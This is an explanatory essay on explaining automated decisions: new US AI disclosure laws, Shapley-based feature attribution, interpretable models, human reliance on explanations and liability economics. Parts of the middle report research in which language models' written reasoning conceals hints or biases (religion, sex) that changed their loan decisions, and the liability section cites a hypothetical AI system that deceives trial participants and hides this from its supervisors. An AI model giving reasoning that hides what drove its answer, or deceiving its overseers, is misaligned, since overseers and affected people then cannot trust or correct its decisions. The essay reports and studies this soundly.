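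The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to a clear explanation when a creditworthiness check involves automated processing. They can also express their view and request a review. National laws must put the directive into effect. Where they do, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds little for a consumer who wants a loan. It matters more to someone whose job application a manager rejected on an AI system's recommendation.

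### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 and never enforced it. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems every year. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces that law from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops most of the controversial duties and concentrates on disclosure.

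Colorado's act covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, but exempts many insurers and health-care organisations. A tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, which is a much lower threshold than New York City's. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so an applicant might have no rights under it if a fraud filter, rather than her credit score, stopped her loan.

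The bank must give notice that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public posting is enough. If it refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain her rights, and tell her how to request more information, including the developer's name and the sources of her data. The vendor must give the bank the information it needs to do this. Either company may withhold trade secrets if it says that it is withholding something.

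The act doesn't list the reasons for the refusal among the things the bank must disclose, but the draft rules that accompany it do. The August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require disclosure of the principal reasons, the applicant's score, any inferences about her and the personal data behind them. Its examples include a tenant who must pay a double deposit because the landlord's system gave her a damage-risk score of 82 out of 100. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) concludes that an employer couldn't use a tool in Colorado if the vendor can't produce the reasons for an individual result, a restriction similar to the one in the 2022 federal guidance for lenders.

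A bank can use one letter to satisfy Colorado and federal credit law, but only if the letter meets both laws' requirements.

The van buyer can then correct the false debt. She can't demand a correction of the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for *meaningful human review* by a trained person who looks at the primary evidence, has the authority to change the decision and doesn't just accept the machine's output. The definition is demanding, but the bank only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a review costs $80 and the bank expects to make $60 from the loan, it will probably argue that the review isn't reasonable.

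### The fight over the details

The attorney general's office published a revised draft in October, and businesses still objected to much of it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, opposes a rule that would make a bank name each source of its data. The draft would also give the bank 15 days to list any third parties that hold relevant data it doesn't have. Crenshaw argues that companies with many suppliers can't trace data this far, and that handing over scores could help rivals or fraudsters reconstruct a model. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

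The names matter a great deal to the van buyer, because if the bank tells her only that it used "consumer reporting agencies", she has to guess which of several brokers merged her file. The Chamber's objection is more convincing for brokers further up the chain, because the bank may never have dealt with them.

The draft also presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a loan officer may agree with the software after examining the file independently. That is true, but the bank can rebut the presumption with its own records, while the applicant can't find out what the officer did. Without some presumption, many deployers would probably decide that the law doesn't cover them, as employers can in New York.

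The act also settles who pays when a covered decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws. A court divides fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. If a court awarded an applicant $50,000 and found the bank 60 per cent at fault and the vendor 40 per cent, the bank's share would be $30,000 and the vendor's $20,000. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. These rules don't help the van buyer, whose problem is a merged file rather than discrimination.

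### A law without an enforcer, for now

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The compliance company GLACIS (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

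Even those cases will have to wait. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, mainly on free-speech and equal-protection grounds, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports. The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. All three parties then agreed to a pause, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) extends it to any replacement law passed in the same session.

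Under the order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the request. If the court ruled on 1 March, for example, the attorney general could not act on anything a company did before 16 March. The van buyer can't sue under the act either, so a bank that ignored her in January would face no penalty under it.

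### California's exemption for banks

California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but they reach fewer systems. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only tools that make a significant decision without human involvement. A tool is out of scope if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Small businesses are also exempt, whereas Colorado's act has no size threshold.

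Where the rules apply, people get more before the decision than they would in Colorado. The business must describe beforehand how the tool works and what happens to anyone who opts out. It must offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. On request, it must explain how the tool processed the person's information and what output it produced. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals can't sue over them.

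The van buyer would probably get none of this from her bank, because the rules are part of California's privacy act, which exempts personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. She would have to rely on the refusal letter that federal law requires.

### What people receive when they ask

Regulators' figures rarely separate requests for an explanation from other requests for personal data, so nobody knows how many refused applicants use the European right. Experience with the wider right of access gives some idea of what they can expect. Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019 for *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020). Vendors fulfilled between 15 and 53 per cent of the requests, and roughly a fifth to a quarter either never replied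 or couldn't be reached. The share of fulfilled requests fell again after the GDPR took effect. Banks have larger compliance departments than app makers and may do better, but an explanation is harder to produce than a copy of somebody's data.

Access requests are regularly among the most common subjects of complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. This suggests that many people who use the right of access are unhappy with the answer, though the complaints don't show what share of users that is.

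The American evidence also covers whether people who find errors get them corrected. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with a researcher's help and disputed the errors they found. About 26 per cent found an error that might matter, and 21 per cent got at least one report changed. But only 13 per cent saw their credit score change, and 5 per cent gained enough to move into a better risk category. So about one in four people who got a correction could expect better terms from a lender. People who check their files without help may do worse.

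### When the reason is true and the loan is still out of reach

The van buyer could easily be one of the other three. Suppose her short credit history also counts against her, and removing the stranger's debt raises her score from 540 to 590. The bank gave an accurate reason, she found the mistake and the broker corrected it, but she is still 10 points short, and these laws don't entitle her to a loan.

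Even if her new score were 640, she could still lose most of what she wanted. American law doesn't require the bank to reopen her application after the broker corrects the file, so she has to apply again. If the bank takes 30 days to send its letter and the broker takes another 30 to investigate, she will have missed the two months of work before she can reapply with the corrected file.

A true reason can also hide a wrong. Suppose the letter cites her short time in her current job. She can confirm that from her records, and there is nothing to correct. But if the bank counts parental leave as a break in employment, the same rule may refuse far more women than men. Her right to an explanation covers only her own case, so it wouldn't let her discover that.

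## Are explanations of AI decisions true, and do they help people catch errors?

A law that entitles the van buyer to the reasons for her refusal depends on the bank knowing them. If the bank adds up points from a table, it knows the reasons. If it uses a large machine-learning model, it usually has to run a second program to estimate which factors affected the model's output. If it uses a language model, it may prompt the model to explain the decision. With either kind of model, the bank can in good faith send her a specific letter that is wrong about why it refused her.

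### Explaining one score

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 using only their income and debt, and lends to anyone who scores at least 45. The average applicant scores 50 and the van buyer scores 35. *Feature attribution* divides this 15-point difference between income and debt.

This is harder than it sounds, because the facts interact. If the software knew only her income, it would predict a score of 60. If it knew only her debt, it would predict 30. So her income adds 10 points if the software learns it first, but only 5 (from 30 to 35) if it already knows her debt. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share out what a group earns together. It averages each fact's effect over every order in which the software could learn the facts:

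share of fact i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty set. There are n facts in all and |S| of them in the set, and v(S) is the score the software predicts when it knows only the facts in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. With two facts, that proportion is always a half:

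income = ½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × (35 − 30) = +7.5

debt = ½ × (30 − 50) + ½ × (35 − 60) = −22.5

The shares add up to −15, the whole gap. With 20 facts, calculating each share exactly would mean considering more than half a million sets, so SHAP, the best-known software of this kind, usually estimates the shares. LIME, another popular program, makes many small changes to the file and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores.

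The bank can now write that debt was the main reason. But she can't tell from the −22.5 how much debt she would have to pay off, or that some of the debt is a stranger's.

A counterfactual explanation, the kind the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough, gives her something to aim for. Suppose that, for someone in her position, each €1,000 less debt adds 5 points, each €1,000 more income adds 2, and she needs 10 more points. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed €2,000 less, or if she had earned €5,000 more. Both statements are true, but the first would lead her to check her list of debts and find the €4,000 that isn't hers, while the second would lead her to look for a better-paid job. A rule that requires only a true counterfactual lets the bank choose which one to give her. Software often picks the smallest change, but somebody still has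 to decide whether €2,000 of debt is a smaller change than €5,000 of income.

### Models that people can read

The bank could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a table that gives a set number of points for each band of income and debt. The applicant could then add up her own score, as SCHUFA says people can do with its new score.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. Her main reason is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation matched the model in every case, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches for 90 per cent of applicants, one applicant in ten gets an account of a decision that the bank's model didn't make.

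Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the program American courts use. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest to explain black boxes trained on home-equity loan data. Rudin's team entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

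The argument for readable models is weaker for images or long passages of free text, because many of those tasks have no readable model that performs equally well. Readable models can also take more expert work to build, and vendors may struggle to charge for a short formula. But those are poor reasons to use a black box for an ordinary loan. Rudin suggested requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which would at least show how much accuracy, if any, was gained by using a model the applicant can't read. A readable model would still have counted the stranger's debt against the applicant, but she would have had a much better chance of noticing the error.

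### Two correct methods, two different reasons

Suppose two brokers' files on the applicant both list the stranger's debt. The bank's model takes off 20 points if either file lists the debt, and another 5 because she has just started her job. One program explains the score by deleting one fact at a time. Deleting either broker's record doesn't change the score, because the other record is still there, so the program reports that only her new job mattered. The Shapley calculation gives −10 to each record and −5 to the job. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things, but only the Shapley result leads her to the error.

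The explanation also depends on which applicants the bank uses for comparison. The van buyer scored 15 points below the average applicant. She would be 35 points below successful applicants, whose average score was 70, and facts about her that had looked ordinary might then become reasons for refusal.

Such conflicts are common in practice. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often differed on which facts mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this problem at work, and there was no agreed way to resolve it. A bank can therefore, without lying, choose the method whose reasons cause it the least trouble. An organisation that wants to deceive can produce explanations that hide the real basis of a decision.

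### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and many now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A bank might give this text as the reasons for a decision. The text would be a faithful explanation only if it matched the process that actually produced the answer.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

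*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

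These results look much better than Anthropic's, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and scored much higher in the second, at 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent. So no single figure is very reliable, but the differences between hints are informative. The reasoning mentioned a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before only 35.5 per cent. In a bank, improper influence is more likely to resemble an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key.

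The applicant would probably not see the model's private reasoning anyway. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers written for the user. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a bank kept the reasoning but sent the applicant only the answer, its files would contain a more honest account of the decision than its letter.

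### Loans, religion and the missing reason

Hints in exam questions are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on invented loan, job and university applications. They used a language model to suggest facts that might affect a decision and to write two versions of each application that differed in that fact. They looked for facts that changed decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, but that the models gave as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

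In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning for only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without mentioning sex. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

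A refused applicant would have received a letter about her debt ratio in which every figure was correct. The method is limited because the software that rewrites an application may change more than it was meant to. Arcuschin and colleagues treat each result as a lead for an audit rather than proof of discrimination. They tested the method by secretly instructing a model to be biased, and the method caught 85 per cent of the hidden biases.

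Written reasoning should be more revealing when a model can't work out the answer without writing down the steps, because the steps then have to contain the information needed to reach it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. This is encouraging for anyone watching for complicated misconduct, but it probably helps much less with loan decisions, because an applicant's religion can sway a model without any calculation.

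Even when a model's reasoning affects its answer, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their working on maths problems and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps began by suggesting that there might be a mistake. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges reading the text were only partly able to identify the important steps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites related research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

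### The case for self-explanations

None of this makes the explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

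gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation removes 30 per cent of its errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information the other models lack.

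But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it avoided taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

The two lines of research are compatible, because an explanation can report the main factors well enough to improve predictions and still omit one that shouldn't have affected the decision. A bank that wants to know roughly how its model treats debt may learn something from the model's explanations, but a regulator looking for religious bias should be much warier of them. The number of times they ask for an explanation also matters, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model given the same input twice can produce different answers and different explanations.

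The newest models may be harder to audit by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading it. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. None of the three reported a full set of faithfulness tests, and they measured different things in different ways, so outsiders can't rank them. Davies and Bearman want developers to report a common set of indicators, partly because a developer would be embarrassed if its results publicly declined. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

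### What an auditor can use

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model without relying on what it writes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents VERITAS, a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into words and tracks how information relevant to the answer develops as the model writes its reasoning. In tests on two models and two sets of cases, VERITAS detected unfaithful reasoning better than existing methods. But the paper warns users to treat the tool's output as a diagnostic aid, not as the truth about the model.

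An auditor could use such a tool to decide where to look. Changing something and seeing what happens gives stronger evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work in which Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this inside models and confirmed that the models' internal representations of race and sex were causing similar biases in hiring decisions. That is closer to proof than any written explanation, though it doesn't fully explain an individual refusal.

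Work of this kind needs access to the model's internals, which a vendor can refuse unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Rerunning applications with one fact changed needs only permission to use the system many times. The bank could do this next week, but the van buyer can't, because she has only one application and one result.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Suppose a loan officer at a bank checks 100 of a model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she follows 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. When each recommendation comes with an explanation, she follows 78 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

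| | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 84 |

Her accuracy has gone up by four points, but she now catches six errors instead of ten. If she was employed to protect people like the van buyer, this is the wrong result, even though the bank would call it an improvement.

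Experiments often find that explanations make people more likely to follow an AI system's advice, whether or not it is right. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, including the wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same with language models' answers to factual questions.

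Some recent results are a little better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it gave separate advice for each type of input. People didn't become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice, but the explanations didn't help them tell right advice from wrong, which the loan officer needs to do.

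In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The tasks and systems varied widely, though, so particular explanations may still work.

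Explanations seem to help people catch errors when they make checking easier. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to do it. A loan officer who reads that "debt contributed −22.5" has nothing to check. If she sees the debt record, with the debtor's date of birth next to the applicant's, she can tell in seconds that the debt is someone else's.

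Other studies also suggest that evidence helps people more than argument does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI system's explanations said they relied on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. That is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have looked for the evidence.

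Matching explanations to people's level of trust in the system may also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested giving people supporting explanations only when their trust was low, and arguments against the system's advice when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. To use this method, a bank would need to know how much its loan officers trusted the system at each moment, which is harder in a branch than in an experiment.

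### What happens to the people who receive them

People may change their behaviour to fit a score, even a wrong one. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023), 566 people played a borrower in a game with real money. An investor could keep 10 units or give them to the borrower, who then received 30 and decided how many to pay back. A machine-learning model predicted from each borrower's questionnaire answers whether they would repay more than 10. Borrowers said what they would repay under each possible prediction before they learned which one was theirs.

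A survey question about returning favours identified borrowers who were inclined to repay generously. When these borrowers learned that the investor had seen a prediction that they would repay little, they repaid 30.9 per cent less than similar borrowers who saw no prediction. Less generous borrowers repaid 32.4 per cent more when they saw a prediction that they would repay well. Correct predictions had no significant effect. Bauer and Gill think the prediction changed what borrowers believed others expected of them, and that an investor who had ignored a prediction of low repayment gave generous borrowers an excuse to keep more.

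The amounts were small, at ten cents a unit, and the survey question was an imperfect guide to character. The borrowers were given no reasons for the prediction, so the experiment tested revealing a score rather than explaining it, and a person who can see why a score is wrong may resist it. Still, a bank would find the effect hard to notice. If it approves someone despite a wrongly low score and then tells her the score, she may repay less, which would make the score look right in the bank's records.

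Explanations can also make people more comfortable with a system without telling them whether it is any good. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's willingness to let the system decide, mainly by improving their attitude towards it. Concerns about privacy remained. Greater acceptance is reasonable if the system is good, but a bank could write an equally reassuring explanation of a system that merges strangers' files. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to explain their systems even if the explanations don't help anyone catch errors.

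### Different explanations for different people

An imperfect explanation can still help an engineer find out why a model makes mistakes. If feature attribution points to the wrong fact in one case out of twenty, looking at a hundred cases may still lead her to a faulty data feed, and she can test her suspicion by fixing the feed. Many organisations don't get even this benefit. Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Making Transparency Advocates*, observe that companies using AI often undervalue explanation methods or don't know about them, even after a decade of research.

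To get evidence that the company can't easily shape, an auditor needs access to the system, a large set of real or invented applications, and the freedom to choose which facts to change. The company's explanations are useful mainly as claims to test. If a bank reports that postcode doesn't affect its decisions, the auditor can swap the postcodes of 1,000 applicants and count how many decisions change.

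An error rate of one in twenty means that the applicant's case may be one of the errors. She has no other cases to compare it with, and she may spend months improving the wrong thing. She needs facts that she can check without trusting the model: the records it used, where they came from, and what the bank would do if one of them changed. The bank knows the first two for certain because they are inputs, and it can find out the third by running her application again with the change. None of this requires anyone to understand the model. A long list of attributions could satisfy an engineer without showing her that the debt belongs to someone else.

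### Human reasons are unreliable too

Loan officers also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. Something very similar happened when language models followed hints. It would be unfair to reject a model for its imperfect explanations and then give the decision to a person whose explanations are no better.

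The comparison is a good reason not to treat human decisions as the safe alternative, but it does little to justify accepting a machine's explanation, because a bank can check a machine in ways that it can't check a person. A bank can rerun an application through a model with only the applicant's religion changed, and do this thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a loan officer can't forget the first version before deciding the second. Checking a model is also more useful, because its faults recur at every bank that uses it.

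This advantage depends on record-keeping. If the vendor replaces the model in March and the van buyer complains in April, the bank can test the system that refused her only if somebody kept the old version, its settings and the exact data it received. If the system is a language model, the bank would also have to run each version of her application many times, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

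## How does liability make a company take care, and when does the incentive fail?

A company can publish its error rate, explain every decision and still leave a fault alone because fixing it costs too much. Liability gives the company a financial reason to fix the fault, because the company has to pay for the harm it causes.

Suppose a company sells software that sets the dose on hospital drug pumps. In any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a faulty update will injure 40 patients, at a cost of $250,000 each, or $10 million in all. Testing each update on a simulated ward would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent. The expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost:

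without testing = 2% × $10 million = $200,000 a year

with testing = 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year

Testing costs $60,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the company would pay for the tests while the patients would benefit, so without liability it has little financial reason to run them.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. It therefore tests, because testing saves it $100,000 a year in expected damages.

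Under negligence, the patients must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. By that test, skipping a $60,000 check that prevents $100,000 of harm is careless. A company that runs the check owes nothing, even if an accident happens anyway. If it skipped the check, it would expect to pay $200,000 a year in damages, so it runs the check under this rule too.

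The $100,000 of expected harm that remains after testing falls on the company under strict liability and on patients under negligence, which affects whether the company sells the software at all. Suppose the software earns $130,000 a year before testing costs. The company makes $70,000 under negligence and keeps selling, but under strict liability it loses $30,000 and withdraws the product. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts in negligence cases consider how carefully a company acted, but seldom whether it should have been doing so much of the risky activity. Withdrawal is the right result if the software's total benefit is $130,000. If patients gain far more than the company earns, strict liability may remove a product that was worth its risks.

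### Victims who don't recover and companies that can't pay

The example so far assumes that every injured patient recovers full damages. In practice, some never learn that software caused their injury, and others can't find a lawyer. The company may also have too few assets to pay what it owes. The table shows the yearly damages the company expects to avoid by testing, which it will compare with the $60,000 cost of testing.

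| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers | $100,000, so it tests | $200,000, so it tests |
| One victim in four recovers | $25,000, so it doesn't test | $50,000, so it doesn't test |
| The company owns only $4 million | $40,000, so it doesn't test | $80,000, so it tests |

Negligence does better in the last row because a company that tests owes no damages, while under strict liability testing only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. Testing is worthwhile for the company under strict liability only if it has assets of at least $6 million, compared with $3 million under negligence.

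This advantage depends on what the patients have to prove. The table is calculated on the assumption that a careless company pays for any accident. But half of the accidents would have happened even with testing, and a court may require patients to prove that the lack of testing caused theirs. If courts could always tell which accidents testing would have prevented, the careless company would pay only for those, and the figures in the negligence column would fall to match those in the strict liability column.

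When only one victim in four recovers damages, courts can restore the incentive by multiplying each award by four. Ten patients would receive $1 million each, so the company would again face a $10 million bill, and testing would be worth its cost under either rule. The right multiplier is 1 divided by the share of the harm that the company would otherwise pay for, so a court has to estimate how many victims never came forward.

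Multiplying damages does not strengthen the incentive to take care if a company already lacks the assets to pay them. A company with $4 million loses the same $4 million whether a court orders it to pay $10 million or $40 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Start-ups are obvious examples, but a rich company can get the same protection by putting a risky product in a small subsidiary.

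A law could instead make the company carry $10 million of insurance. If the insurer can check whether the company tests, a fair premium is $100,000 with testing and $200,000 without, so testing again saves the company more than the $60,000 it costs. If the insurer can't check, it must charge the same either way, and the company saves $60,000 by not testing. The company has little reason to buy this cover unless the law requires it, because it would pay $200,000 to avoid its own expected losses of $80,000.

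### When should government set rules instead?

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation. For AI, some favor liability and others favor regulation.

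Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than the government about a risk and how to reduce it, because it lets them choose the precautions. AI developers, for example, can run tests on their models that no regulator can run without their permission. The government knows more about some harms, though, because it can compare results from many companies.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which is a reason to use regulation for the largest risks. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as about $10 billion worldwide, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States as about $16 trillion. The richest AI developers might survive a $10 billion bill, but none could pay $16 trillion. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company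 has no financial reason to care whether the damage could be ten times larger. After the worst disasters, there might also be no working courts, or no one left to bring a claim.

Regulation also has an advantage over liability when companies are likely to escape a lawsuit, as they are for many AI harms. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The incentive to take care is also weaker when several companies contribute to a harm, even if all of them are identified. Suppose a court holds four companies strictly liable for the pump accident and divides the damages equally between the software company, the developer of the AI model inside the software, the pump manufacturer and the hospital's owner. A $60,000 test that prevents $100,000 of harm now saves the company that runs it only $25,000. The four could agree to share the cost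 of the test, but they would have to identify the risk and negotiate before the accident. A negligence rule works better if the court can tell who was careless, because a company must pay all the damages if it alone was careless.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must also inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage disappears when there are many losses, each too small to justify a lawsuit, as the van buyer's may be.

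Shavell thought the law broadly followed this reasoning already, leaving most ordinary accidents to liability and adding regulation for risks such as fire and pollution. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows mathematically that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. The regulator sets a minimum that binds even companies with no money, and the threat of damages gives companies that can pay a reason to do more when they know their product is unusually dangerous. The minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, which is useful when regulators know as little as they do about AI.

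### Paying for near misses

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. In a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for relying on liability much more heavily, including for catastrophes.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes starting with strict liability for developers of the most advanced models, which American law already imposes on people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Under negligence, a driver who hits someone can be held liable for speeding or texting, but courts don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the tests were not enough. Strict liability would give the developer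 a reason to look for better tests or to wait.

To reach disasters that no company could pay for, Weil would have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that something much worse could have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

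expected catastrophic harm = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still exists and courts still function.

The sum covers the full risk only if reckless use of such a system nearly always leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If only one such use in ten did, a company would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Awards that large would soon reach the limit of what companies can pay. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if ten do. If the largest insurable loss were $10 billion, punitive damages could cover harm of up to $10 trillion in the first case and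 $100 billion in the second.

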